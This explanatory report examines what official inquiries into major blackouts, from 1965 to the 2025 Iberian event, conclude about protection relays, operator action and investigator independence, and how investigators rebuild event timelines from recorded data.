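# What blackout inquiries conclude about automatic responses and operator action

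## How a grid is controlled and what a blackout inquiry examines

A blackout is the loss of electricity across a city, a region or a whole country. Most interruptions are small and start on the local wires that feed streets and houses. The large ones start on the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power from generators to the places that use it. After a large blackout, a government, a regulator or an association of grid companies usually opens a formal inquiry, which ends in a published report. Investigators collect recordings from power stations and substations, interview on-duty staff, rebuild the sequence of events and recommend changes.

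These inquiries go back to 1965 and are the best available evidence of how automatic equipment and people behave while a grid is failing. They have also changed grids. Dagle and Overbye (2023), engineers who worked on the investigation of the 2003 North American blackout, trace mandatory reliability standards and the faster spread of satellite-synchronised sensors to that event. The reports are now also relevant to how far engineers should let controllers trained on data or simulation make decisions on a grid.

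### Frequency and voltage

All the conventional generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. Grids store little of the electricity they carry, although batteries have begun to change that, so generators have to produce power as customers use it. When they produce too little, the missing power comes at first from the energy of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When they produce too much, they speed up and the frequency rises.

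When a grid suddenly runs short of power, its frequency starts to fall at a rate of *f* × *ΔP* / 2*E*, where *f* is the frequency, *ΔP* the shortfall and *E* the energy stored in all the spinning machines. If a 50-hertz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses a one-gigawatt power station, for example, the frequency drops by 0.125 hertz each second. If nothing else responds, it reaches 49 hertz after about eight seconds, and at that frequency continental European grids start to disconnect customers automatically. Control-room operators can do little in that time.

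Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a generator anywhere can help to restore it. In July 1996 the loss of about 1,000 megawatts in Wyoming lowered the frequency of the whole western North American grid from 60 to 59.9 hertz, and turbines from Canada to Mexico responded. The figure comes from the disturbance report of the Western Systems Coordinating Council, then the grid's reliability body, which the Bonneville Power Administration (2023) released. Larger deviations make turbine blades vibrate and can damage them, so power stations disconnect automatically when the frequency strays too far, which deepens the shortage.

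Voltage has to be controlled locally because it depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but flows into and out of the magnetic and electric fields of motors, transformers and lines many times a second. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that reactive power travels only short distances when lines are heavily loaded. A spare generator 500 kilometres away can therefore do little for the local voltage, although it can hold up the frequency.

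Transmission lines produce reactive power when lightly loaded and consume a lot of it when heavily loaded, so voltage tends to rise when the grid carries little power and fall when it carries a lot. Low voltage can keep falling until it collapses, while high voltage can break down insulation and cause generators to disconnect to protect themselves. Most large conventional generators adjust their reactive output automatically. System operators, the organisations that run transmission grids in real time, also have capacitors, which supply reactive power, and shunt reactors, which absorb it.

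### Layers of control, from milliseconds to years

Power divides among all the connected paths, with more of it taking the paths of lower impedance (the alternating-current counterpart of resistance), so operators cannot simply send it down a chosen line. When one line drops out, its flow moves at once to the others. Those lines heat up, stretch and sag, and an overloaded one may touch a tree. All the layers of control deal with some version of this problem, on very different timescales.

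Protection relays are the fastest layer of grid control. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a set limit. Engineers call this disconnection a trip. On a high-voltage line, it can take three cycles, or a twentieth of a second. Most relays act on readings from their own end of the line or their own machine, and they are designed to protect that equipment from damage, whether or not the rest of the grid can withstand its loss. This can lead to a cascade, a series of trips in which each one makes the next more likely.

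Within seconds, speed governors on turbines open their valves to let in more steam or water, and voltage regulators change the generators' reactive output. If that is not enough, automatic schemes called safety nets cause a limited, planned loss to prevent a larger one. Automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers when frequency or voltage falls below a set value. Other schemes deliberately split the grid into islands, each with its own generators and customers. The Western Systems Coordinating Council argued that steam-driven power stations need hours to return after shutting down, so cutting off a tenth of customers, most of them for less than half an hour, is better than losing everyone.

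Control room operators act over minutes. They monitor the grid through an energy management system (EMS), software that gathers measurements, raises alarms and analyses the state of the network. They can change the output of generators, switch lines, capacitors and reactors, telephone neighbouring operators and, as a last resort, disconnect customers by hand. Planning and markets work hours to years ahead, determining the next day's generation schedule, the next season's maintenance and which lines a company builds.

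Which layer of control handles a task is partly a matter of choice. In April 2025, Spain's system operator still switched its shunt reactors by hand. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the expert panel's briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use in the last minute or so before the blackout, and manual switching took too long to bring in the rest. Automatic switching would have moved this task from the operators to a faster layer.

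Blackouts tend to have a slow phase, lasting minutes or hours, when operators can still change the outcome, and a fast phase, lasting seconds or a few minutes, when only automatic equipment can.

### N-1 security and the 30-minute rule

Because equipment can fail without warning, operators run the grid so that it can withstand the worst single failure. A grid has N-1 security when it can lose any one major element, such as its largest generator or most important line, and stay within its limits (N stands for all the elements in service). The limits apply to line temperature, voltage, and stability, meaning that the generators stay in step with each other. Maintaining N-1 security costs money because it leaves capacity idle and sometimes requires running more expensive power stations.

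After losing a component, a grid may still supply every customer and yet be insecure, because the next loss could make it fail. Operators then have to work out the new worst case and adjust the grid until it could survive that one too. In 2003, the operating policy of NERC, the North American reliability council that the industry founded after the 1965 blackout, required them to do this as soon as practical and within 30 minutes at most. Australia's electricity rules also set a 30-minute limit.

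The half hour assumes that a second failure is unlikely to happen within that time. If an area loses one major element a week by pure chance, the probability of an independent second loss within 30 minutes of the first is about 0.3%. But the Task Force warned that several losses in one area are likely to be connected. Hot weather makes every line sag, for example, and one lightning strike can take out two lines that share a tower. Operators in some areas, including dense cities, therefore run the grid to survive two simultaneous losses. Elsewhere the grid copes well with one or two failures but is fragile against more unless operators readjust it in between. So investigators check early on whether the grid was N-1 secure before the first trip and whether its operators knew.

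### Where inquiries put the causes

Lightning strikes and trees touching lines are routine, and a secure grid survives them. Investigators treat them as triggers and look for the reasons the grid failed. These reasons fall into five categories.

- Protection settings are the limits and time delays at which relays, and the protection built into generators, disconnect equipment. A limit can be too tight, or two devices can have settings that do not fit together.
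- Control software includes the EMS with its alarms, its state estimator (which combines measurements with a grid model to calculate the most likely present state of the network) and its contingency analysis (which tests what would happen if each important element were lost next). The control logic inside power stations belongs here too. It was among the main causes of Curaçao's 2025 blackout in a review that the island's regulator commissioned, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Report Reveals Chain of Events Behind Curaçao’s August 2025 Blackout*.
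- Operators: what the people in control rooms did, what they failed to do, and what they told their neighbours.
- Planning covers everything settled beforehand, from network studies and tree-cutting to spare capacity, staff training and emergency procedures.
- Market design means the rules that decide who generates, who must provide services such as voltage control, and what happens to those who do not. In Spain in 2025, for example, a conventional generator that missed its reactive-power target suffered no financial consequence.

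The categories of cause overlap. A relay with the wrong limit is a fault in both protection and planning, because an engineer chose the limit, perhaps years earlier and on the basis of a study. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978) lists a badly designed relay circuit alongside a series of operator failures, and then holds the company's management responsible. Identifying a cause does not establish legal liability. ENTSO-E's panel said in its briefing that it left liability to the national authorities.

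### Rule-based automation and learned controllers

Grids have relied on automation for decades, but Dagle and Overbye point out that people still control much of what happens. Most of the automation that acts on the grid is rule-based, meaning an engineer specified the condition and the action in advance. In 1996, the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming had a typical example, called a remedial action scheme. If the station lost two of its main transmission lines, the scheme shut down two of its four generating units so that the remaining lines would not overload. The Western Systems Coordinating Council's investigators could compare what the scheme did with what its designers had intended, and found that it had worked correctly.

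A learned controller chooses grid actions based on training with data or simulation. In reinforcement learning, one common method, a program tries actions on a simulated grid many thousands of times, and the training strengthens the choices that score well. The result is usually a large set of numbers that doesn't explicitly state, for example, the voltage at which to connect a shunt reactor. Investigators could still check whether the controller acted as it had in tests, but they would have no written rule to compare its actions with.

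Whether a controller is rule-based or learned depends on where its rule comes from, not on its speed or complexity. Software that works out the cheapest schedule of generators can be very complicated, but it is rule-based because engineers wrote the equations it solves. A trained model that forecasts tomorrow's wind is not a controller, because it doesn't choose an action. A trained model that recommends a switching step to an operator is in between, because the choice is learned but a person carries it out.

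### The inquiries

Twelve inquiries or groups of inquiries supply most of the evidence, but they do not all measure the size of a blackout in the same way. The Federal Power Commission (1965) counted the people affected, about 30 million across 80,000 square miles. The committee that India's Ministry of Power appointed in 2012 gave the load, the power that customers were drawing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC counted customers in their *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012). A customer is a metered account, so a whole family or factory counts as one. In 1996, western North America had about 20 million customers for 59 million people, or nearly three people per customer.

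Official reports sometimes confuse customers with people. The Western Systems Coordinating Council counted just over 2 million customers for the outage of 2 July 1996, but the Task Force later printed 2 million people. The Task Force's figure for August 1996 probably contains the same error, and the table gives both figures in customers. For Iberia, *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), puts the population affected at nearly 60 million, and the trade site Digital Substation gives the lost load as 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. The panel in the table's last row has 49 members from system operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. UCTE, in the rows for Italy and for Europe in 2006, was the association of continental system operators before ENTSO-E.

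| Date | Place | Size | Investigating body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1965 | Northeastern US, Ontario | 30 million people | Federal Power Commission |
| 13 July 1977 | New York City, Westchester County | Over 8 million people | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff |
| 2 July and 10 August 1996 | Western North America | 2 million and 7.5 million customers | Western Systems Coordinating Council |
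| 14 August 2003 | Northeastern and Midwestern US, Ontario | 50 million people | U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force |
| 28 September 2003 | Italy | About 56 million people | UCTE |
| 4 November 2006 | Continental Europe | Over 15 million households | UCTE |
| 8 September 2011 | Arizona, southern California, Baja California | 2.7 million customers | FERC and NERC staff |
| 30 and 31 July 2012 | Northern and eastern India | 36,000 and 48,000 megawatts | Committee of the Ministry of Power |
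| 28 September 2016 | South Australia | About 850,000 customers | Australian Energy Market Operator |
| 9 August 2019 | Great Britain | About 1.1 million customers | National Grid ESO (system operator); Ofgem (regulator) |
| February 2021 | Texas and neighbouring states | Over 4.5 million people in Texas | FERC, NERC and regional reliability bodies |
| 28 April 2025 | Spain, Portugal | Nearly 60 million people | ENTSO-E expert panel |

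Smaller inquiries from 2026 include the Curaçao review and ENTSO-E's final report on a blackout in North Macedonia, which Balkan Green Energy News reported in April as another case of overvoltage.

To judge one of these inquiries, a reader first needs to know who wrote it, how independent they were, and what recordings they used to rebuild the sequence of events. That sequence shows when the slow phase ended and the fast phase began, which limits what anyone could fairly have expected of the relays and safety nets, the alarms and software, and the operators. The reader has to check all three before dividing the causes among the five places. The next questions are how power was restored and whether anyone carried out the recommendations on winter protection of power stations, on voltage control and ride-through (the ability of a generator or large load to stay connected during a brief disturbance),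 and on what neighbouring system operators can see of each other's grids. The last question is which grid decisions a learned controller could take, and how much of the answer the inquiries can support.

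## Checking who investigated and how independent they were

Most of the people who know what happened in a blackout have something to lose from an inquiry. The system operator has the best recordings and often the only full model of its grid, the generating companies know their own protection settings, and the regulator wrote or approved many of the rules. Before relying on an inquiry, a reader should therefore find out who appointed the investigators, who they were, whose data they used, and whether they could force anyone to hand over evidence. The reader should also check whether the investigators were allowed to assign liability. If they weren't, they could still describe a company's failings in detail, and the absence of a finding of fault doesn't clear anyone.

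The Iberian blackout of April 2025 is a good case to practise on, because four groups with different interests published accounts of it.

### Four accounts of the Iberian blackout

The Spanish government's committee reported first. The National Security Council ordered it two days after the blackout, and Sara Aagesen Muñoz, the minister responsible for energy, chaired it. The other members were officials, mostly from her ministry and from military, intelligence and civilian cybersecurity bodies. Neither the system operator, Red Eléctrica, nor the generating companies were members. Two people from the energy regulator, CNMC, attended the electricity working group as guests. The committee was independent of the companies but not of the government, which makes energy policy and owns a fifth of Red Eléctrica's parent company.

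The committee also had no power to demand evidence. Companies supplied information voluntarily, according to the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*, the published version of the committee's findings. The committee asked 67 of the companies for permission to publish what they had sent. One agreed, six refused, three wanted to approve the text first and 57 gave no express permission, so the published version omits some details of individual power stations. The committee finished on 16 June, well within a three-month European deadline, with some information still missing.

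Red Eléctrica published its own report two days later, as Spanish operating rules required. Red Eléctrica (2025) used the company's control-system records and whatever other companies had sent by then. It concluded that some plants had disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, and that conventional power stations had not absorbed the reactive power the rules required. It found no fault with the company's own scheduling, which assumed that every power station would meet its obligations. It concentrated on events after noon because it judged the earlier ones insignificant. The government committee went back to voltage swings in the preceding weeks, and the European panel put the first significant variations at 10:30. Concentrating on events after noon leaves out hours when Red Eléctrica could still have called up more power stations.

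Endesa and Iberdrola, two of the largest Spanish generating companies, commissioned a study from three professors at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid. In *Resumen del informe preliminar*, Rouco Rodríguez, Lobato Miguélez and Echavarren Cerezo (2025) used unpublished data from the two companies and held Red Eléctrica mainly responsible. They argued that it had scheduled too few conventional generators in the south and centre of Spain, with only one gas-fired combined-cycle unit running in Andalusia. They calculated how much renewable generation the grid could have lost before overvoltage protection started to act. At Carmona, a substation in Andalusia, the margin was 1,268 megawatts, and it would have been 2,758 with the seven gas units that Red Eléctrica scheduled two days later.

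These figures are approximate. Red Eléctrica refused to give Endesa and Iberdrola the output of its state estimator, citing confidentiality, so the professors had to build their own starting point. They also assumed that plants across two regions disconnected in proportion to each other, which they acknowledged did not happen. The same two companies later sponsored the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute.

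The fourth account came from the expert panel that ENTSO-E set up on 12 May 2025. European rules require such a panel after a major grid incident. Klaus Kaschnitz of the Austrian system operator and Richárd Balog of the Hungarian one led it, because the blackout had not affected either company. Red Eléctrica (2026) counted 49 members, 30 from regulators and 19 from system operators and regional coordination centres. ENTSO-E's member list includes seven people from the two countries that lost power: one from each system operator, three from the Spanish regulator, CNMC, and two from the Portuguese regulator. The regulators were a check on the operators, but some of them were also judging rules they oversaw.

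Generating companies and distribution companies, which run the lower-voltage networks, had no seats on the panel. *Data access on Spanish blackout is lacking, electricity lobby group finds* (Rinaldi, 2025) reports that Kristian Ruby, the head of the industry group Eurelectric, complained about this and accused Red Eléctrica and ENTSO-E of not sharing data. There is also no second European opinion to compare with the panel's. The regional coordination centres investigated separately, but their conclusions went into the panel's report, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*.

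### Where the Iberian accounts disagree

All four groups say that high voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further. They disagree most about Red Eléctrica's decisions and about an oscillation (a rhythmic swing of power and voltage across the grid) that began at about 12:03.

| Question | Government committee | Red Eléctrica | Rouco and colleagues | European panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
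| Did Red Eléctrica schedule enough power stations to control voltage? | No; fewer than in earlier weeks, and it did not replace one that dropped out the evening before | Yes, if all had met their obligations | No, above all in the south and centre | Did not list the schedule as a cause, according to Red Eléctrica |
| Did one plant drive the 12:03 oscillation? | It matched the operation of one installation | Yes, probably | Unproven; they read it as a swing between Iberia and the rest of Europe | Yes, a plant in Badajoz, according to Red Eléctrica |
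| What did the measures against the oscillations do? | Helped to damp them but pushed the voltage up | Damped them effectively | Damped them, but cut the margin at Carmona by more than half | Damped them; voltage rose but stayed within limits |

The dispute over scheduling is partly about whether a system operator may plan a day on the assumption that every power station will do what the rules require, a question that more data would not settle. The government committee, Red Eléctrica and the panel all found that conventional power stations had absorbed less reactive power than expected, although the committee worded this cautiously. The professors found that too few of these stations were running. The two findings are compatible, and the committee reported both.

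The panel's work carries more weight than the others' where it confirms what an interested party found. For instance, in Red Eléctrica's own simulation, the blackout did not happen if the conventional stations absorbed more reactive power. Red Eléctrica reported that panel members from outside the company had run simulations with the same result.

Red Eléctrica's reading of the panel's report as a whole needs more care. The company headed its statement "Red Eléctrica no falló" (Red Eléctrica did not fail) and maintained that the report showed no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout. But the panel had left liability to the national authorities, so it could not clear anyone. Red Eléctrica's list of the main causes also omits two that appear in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). These are the manual switching of shunt reactors and Spain's high upper voltage limit,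 which left little room before generators disconnected. pv magazine read the same 440-page report as spreading responsibility among Red Eléctrica, the generators and the regulatory framework. The engineers' college of Catalonia (COEIC, 2026) took the safest course by treating causes and responsibilities separately, saying that engineers could speak only about causes.

### How the panel got its data

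The panel had a legal mandate but did not get the evidence quickly. The affected system operators had to report to it, but generating and distribution companies owned much of the data it needed. The panel first wrote to Red Eléctrica, pointing to the legal framework, to get these companies to send their data. Red Eléctrica replied that the companies were reluctant, citing confidentiality. On 28 May ENTSO-E therefore asked the Spanish minister for help in a formal letter, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025). It promised to keep the data confidential and offered to get them from the government's own investigation, directly from their owners, or through Red Eléctrica, which would soon publicly blame some of those owners.

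On 24 June Aagesen Muñoz (2025) sent ENTSO-E a link to her committee's published report and offered to clarify it. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) reports that every party had provided data by mid-July, although the panel was still checking the data's completeness and quality. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026), citing the panel's summary, reports that the system operators in Portugal and France had collected other companies' data and passed them on in good time.

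Several owners of plants that had disconnected before the blackout told the panel they had no fault records, so it could not establish why those plants had tripped. Distribution companies had no production figures for generators smaller than one megawatt, mostly rooftop solar, so the panel had to rely on totals that two inverter manufacturers volunteered.

The independence of outside experts needs checking, as it does for inquiries. Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* includes comments from four academics. One of them, Álvaro de la Puente Gil, an electrical engineer at the University of León, called the result technically sound but not definitive in every detail. The centre asked all four to declare any conflicts of interest, and none had replied when it published.

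### Italy and North America in 2003

Blackouts that cross a border can produce rival national accounts. On 28 September 2003, a Swiss line carrying power towards Italy tripped at 03:01 after a flashover to a tree, and a second Swiss line overloaded. About ten minutes later ETRANS, the Swiss coordination centre, phoned the Italian system operator, GRTN, and asked it to cut imports by 300 megawatts. GRTN did so within another ten minutes, but this was not enough. The second line tripped at 03:25, and almost all of Italy lost power within minutes.

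The Swiss side complained that Italy had reacted too slowly. The Italians answered that ETRANS had called late, had not made the urgency clear and had asked for too little. The official inquiries also divided along these lines. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy focused on the strain that cross-border trading put on the grid rather than on the operators, whereas the Italian and French energy regulators, in a joint report, blamed the way the Swiss operators had handled the loss of the first line. The committee of UCTE, the operators' association, found too little urgency about the second line and inadequate requests to Italy. Its finding is more persuasive than either national one because UCTE included operators from both sides. But UCTE had its own interest, since it had written the security rules that failed to prevent the blackout.

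The U.S. and Canadian governments ran the inquiry into the North American blackout of August 2003. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien ordered it the day after the blackout. The U.S. energy secretary and Canada's natural resources minister chaired the Task Force, whose members included the heads of energy and nuclear regulators. Officials and contractors investigated, and they took comments at three public meetings and two technical conferences before finishing.

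The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force had no power company among its members, so it could freely criticise NERC, the industry's own reliability council. It found that NERC had "no structural independence from the industry it represents" and no authority to enforce its standards, which NERC's members voted on. The Task Force recommended funding that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversaw, and an independent source of information on reliability.

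Even so, the Task Force relied on a NERC team to determine which NERC rules the companies had broken. The team's list in the final report dropped two violations that were in the interim report and added three new ones. The government members also had a stake in the inquiry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose chairman sat on the Task Force, had opened wholesale electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. The Task Force left the effect of competition on reliability to a separate independent study.

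### System operators that reviewed themselves

In South Australia in 2016 and Great Britain in 2019, the system operator wrote the main technical report on its own blackout. Both operators explained the sequence of events within months and gave much of their attention to generators that had behaved unexpectedly. Regulators then investigated matters that the operators had less reason to examine.

The Australian Energy Regulator published a compliance review in December 2018. It found that the Australian Energy Market Operator itself had breached procedures, but did not think any of the breaches had caused the blackout. The regulator also took four wind farm operators to court for failing to meet their technical standards, and won penalties.

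In Britain, National Grid ESO, the electricity system operator, reported that it held the reserve power the rules required. Ofgem, the energy regulator, did not find that the operator had broken its obligations, but in January 2020 it criticised the procedures for checking new generators, which relied heavily on the generators' own assurances. The owners of the two power stations at the centre of the event agreed to pay £4.5 million each. Ofgem also questioned whether the operator should remain part of National Grid, the group that owned the transmission lines in England and Wales. In 2024 the government moved system operation to a separate public company.

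Neither regulator overturned the operator's account of what had tripped and when. So an operator's self-review is a reasonable source for the sequence of events, but a weaker one for judging whether the operator should have prepared better.

### The case for a permanent investigator

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents, is a permanent agency separate from the aviation regulator and can subpoena evidence. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation, and U.S. law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear what it writes. By contrast, Spain's committee could only ask for cooperation. It could also pass what it learned to authorities with power to impose penalties, subject to the protection against self-incrimination, so a cautious company had good reason to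 send as little as possible.

A permanent body could also investigate near misses. Rouco Rodríguez and colleagues report that on 22 April 2025, six days before the Iberian blackout, high voltage tripped protection at ten railway substations and disconnected an oil refinery in Cartagena and four solar plants. European rules call for an expert panel only for the two most serious of four classes of incident. In 2004 the Task Force recommended a "standing framework" for investigations. Europe now has one, but it is a procedure for assembling a new panel each time.

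The usual argument for letting insiders investigate is that only they have the models and the data. The Comillas study supports this, since even professors working for two large generating companies had to approximate the state of the grid. Engineers who know a particular grid well mostly work for its operator, and a national investigator might wait decades for a large blackout to investigate.

This is a good reason to involve insiders, but a weaker reason to let them write the conclusions. The Safety Board has airlines and manufacturers supply specialists for the fact-finding, while its own staff write the analysis. Outsiders chaired the Iberian panel, but Red Eléctrica's representative belonged to the body that agreed the findings. A permanent investigator with legal powers would probably have saved the panel several weeks of letters, but it could not have obtained fault records that the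 plants never made. In 2004 the Task Force recommended requirements for collecting such data, and in 2026 the European panel was still asking for a standard way to collect it.

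## Rebuilding the sequence of events from recorded data

An inquiry's conclusions about causes depend on its timeline. A cascade can trip hundreds of lines and generators within minutes, and dozens of companies record the trips on devices with different clocks. If investigators put two trips in the wrong order, they may mistake an effect for a cause and recommend changes to equipment that worked properly.

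Investigators collect the records, correct the timestamps, put the events in order, match them to a computer model of the grid, and use the model to test explanations. The inquiry into the 2003 North American blackout is the clearest example, because its investigators had to do much of this by hand.

### Collecting the records

No single device records everything. Relays and fault recorders sample voltage and current many times per cycle, so their data can show what a relay measured when it tripped. Control rooms poll their substations every few seconds, which is enough to follow a slow overload but not to establish the order of events in a cascade. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) are sensors that record voltage and current with satellite-synchronised time stamps many times a second, more often than control rooms poll but less often than fault recorders sample. Operators' logs and telephone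 recordings show what people knew and when.

Many recorders overwrite old data, so investigators first have to make sure companies save it. According to NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC told grid companies three days after the blackout to keep their state-estimator, relay and fault-recorder data from 08:00 to 17:00. By 22 August it had also asked for event logs and network diagrams and extended the period to 22:00. Many companies sent more than NERC requested. The U.S. Department of Energy meanwhile interviewed operators, engineers and computer staff at their control centres.

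The investigators started with what the regional reliability bodies already had, but soon found that they needed people who knew the local equipment. They brought in experts from the affected areas and had each team build the sequence of events for one region. They also set up a database to reconcile conflicting time stamps on thousands of events. NERC published a first timeline on 12 September, four weeks after the blackout, concentrating on what led up to the cascade.

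### Correcting the clocks

An example with invented numbers shows why the clocks matter. Two neighbouring substations, Ashby and Brook, each lose a line shortly after a power station elsewhere shuts down. Both record the resulting dip in frequency, which reaches them within about a tenth of a second of each other. Brook's log puts the dip 1.8 seconds later than Ashby's, so Brook's clock runs about 1.8 seconds ahead.

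| Event (invented) | Time in the substation's log | Time on Ashby's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency dip, recorded at Ashby | 14:10:05.0 | 14:10:05.0 |
| Frequency dip, recorded at Brook | 14:10:06.8 | 14:10:05.0 |
| Ashby's line trips | 14:10:07.2 | 14:10:07.2 |
| Brook's line trips | 14:10:08.4 | 14:10:06.6 |

In the raw logs, Ashby's line trips 1.2 seconds before Brook's, so an investigator might conclude that its loss overloaded Brook's line. After correction for the difference between the two clocks, Brook's line trips 0.6 seconds before Ashby's, and the investigator might conclude the reverse. The order depends only on the difference between the clocks, so the investigator doesn't need to know which one was right. To compare the trips with events elsewhere, though, the investigator would have to tie one of the clocks to a trusted reference such as a satellite signal.

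The correction also has a margin of error, here about a tenth of a second. A lead of 0.6 seconds is therefore enough to tell which line tripped first, but a lead of 0.05 seconds would not be. To establish that the first trip caused the second, the investigator still has to show that losing Brook's line would have pushed enough power onto Ashby's to trip it.

In 2003 investigators had to rebuild the sequence of events across a large part of North America. Robert Cummings, who led one of NERC's investigation teams, recalls that almost none of the fault recorders and relays followed a common time standard. The control-room data were little better, because systems polled the substations every four seconds and often a computer stamped the time only when the data reached the control centre. So the team looked for an event that two nearby recorders had both captured, calculated the offset between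 their clocks, and then did the same with a third recorder and a fourth. Cummings calls this "daisy chaining", and it took several person-months.

Errors can add up along such a chain. If each link were wrong by a tenth of a second in the same direction, the eleventh recorder would be one second out. The team therefore built chains along several parallel paths and compared them. Companies had also recently installed satellite-synchronised recorders on the lines between Michigan and Ontario, which gave the team a reference point.

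### Matching the sequence to a grid model

A timeline gives only the order of events. To explain that order, investigators need a model that calculates how power redistributes after each trip.

Engineers normally enter what each power station produces and what customers use into a power-flow model, which calculates the voltages and the flow on every line. After a blackout, they know some of the voltages and flows from recordings but are less sure what customers were using at each point. Cummings describes how his colleagues repeatedly adjusted the customer demand in the model until the calculated values came close to the measured ones, then did the same for later moments in the disturbance. They could do this for the hour before 16:10, while lines were tripping one by one. After that the grid was changing too fast for this method, and they needed simulations that follow the generators' motion.

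The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force compared the model with measured flows on five major circuits around Cleveland and Akron at 15:05, just before the first important line failure, and published the results. The errors ranged from 0.2 to 3.6 percent, so the model would have been off by at most 18 megawatts for a line carrying 500 megawatts. That is accurate enough to show which lines were near their limits. However, the grid was in a steady state at the time, so the check is little evidence of how well the model would reproduce the swings of the cascade an hour later.

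With the matched model, investigators simulated more than 800 possible failures on the grid as it stood at 15:05. The grid would have survived any one of them, including the loss of the line that was about to trip, so it was N-1 secure. The result also ruled out that the grid was already bound to fail, whatever its operators did next.

### Counterfactual simulation

In a counterfactual simulation, investigators re-run the model with one thing changed to see whether the blackout still happens. The unchanged run must first reproduce the real event. Otherwise, a difference between the two runs could come from faults in the model.

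The European panel used this method on the Iberian blackout. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), larger reserves of reactive power could prevent the simulated cascade. Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe when the simulation included more energy stored in spinning machines. The second result is more useful because a shortage of spinning machines had been a popular explanation, and the simulation suggests that it was not sufficient on its own.

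When a counterfactual simulation shows that one change would have prevented a blackout, other changes might have prevented it too. If a grid collapses because it lacks reactive power, the model might show that more power stations, stations that followed the rules more closely, or faster switching of reactors would each have prevented the collapse. A system operator will tend to test whether the stations obeyed the rules, and a generating company will tend to test whether the operator scheduled enough of them. Both can get the answer they hoped for from a sound model. Readers therefore need to know which changes the investigators tried, as well as which ones worked.

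In a chapter on investigations in general, EPRI recommends keeping data collection separate from interpretation to guard against confirmation bias. In 2003 NERC's teams set out to prove or disprove each theory put to them. They rejected low voltage as the cause because, although northeastern Ohio had been close to a voltage collapse, the events needed to start one had not occurred.

The method is also weaker on grids with a lot of solar and wind power. These plants connect through inverters, which are electronic converters whose behaviour depends on their software. Cummings argues that the usual models do not remotely reflect that behaviour, and cites a 2020 review by NERC and the western reliability council that compared models of inverter-based plants with measurements. A simulation can therefore closely match a grid's state before a disturbance and still be wrong about which plants would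 have stayed connected during it.

### Rules on disturbance recording

Investigators had complained about unsynchronized clocks long before 2003. In its review of earlier outages, the Task Force noted that companies involved in the December 1982 blackout in the western United States had not tied their time records to a common standard, which made the situation harder to assess even as it unfolded. The Task Force's own investigators had the same problem with the 2003 blackout.

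In 2004 the Task Force recommended that regulators require satellite-synchronised recorders at every type of facility whose data a future inquiry might need. NERC's standards became mandatory in 2007. One of them, PRC-018, required recorders' clocks to stay within two milliseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. But the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission never approved the companion standard under which regional bodies were to decide which sites needed recorders. A fuller standard, PRC-002-2, took effect in 2016. It set a method for choosing sites and kept the two-millisecond limit. Owners had to keep their data retrievable for ten days and hand them over within 30 days of a request.

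In several disturbances from 2016 onwards, ordinary transmission-line faults caused solar plants to disconnect or briefly stop producing power. Cummings reports that investigators had little or no recording of the voltage and current waveforms at the plants. Control-room polling was almost useless, and even PMUs were too slow to capture the behavior of inverters, which react in milliseconds. NERC has since written a separate recording standard, PRC-028, for inverter-based plants.

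The EU's 2016 connection code requires larger new power stations to have fault recorders but mostly exempts stations that already existed, so the owner of a plant with no fault record may not have broken any rule.

### Gaps in the Iberian record

The Iberian investigators had much better clocks than investigators had in 2003, but they took longer to produce a timeline. The panel's factual report came out on 3 October 2025, more than five months after the blackout. It was far fuller than NERC's first timeline, but ENTSO-E said in August that difficulty getting good data had put the work behind a more ambitious schedule.

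*Six months after the Iberian blackout* (Modern Power Systems, 2025) shows that the timeline gave the times of some events to the millisecond but gave no cause for many of them.

| Time on 28 April 2025 | Change | Cause, as the panel understood it in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | 208 MW of distributed wind and solar lost | Unknown |
| Same period | Net load on distribution networks up by about 317 MW | Small generators disconnecting, higher demand, or both |
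| 12:32:57 | 355 MW lost near Granada | Overvoltage protection at a transformer |
| 12:33:16 | About 725 MW lost near Badajoz | Unknown |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | About 930 MW lost across five provinces | Overvoltage protection in some cases, unknown in most |

The two completely unexplained losses of generation total more than 900 megawatts, over a third of the roughly 2,500 megawatts in the table. Data from inverter manufacturers later let the panel attribute part of the rise in net load to rooftop solar. The final report still gave no reason for the 208 megawatts, according to Power Magazine.

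Investigators can use the speed at which the grid's frequency fell to estimate how much lost generation is missing from their records. On that basis, the last group of losses was probably over 1,100 megawatts, not the 930 recorded. The frequency data cannot show which plants made up the difference or why they disconnected.

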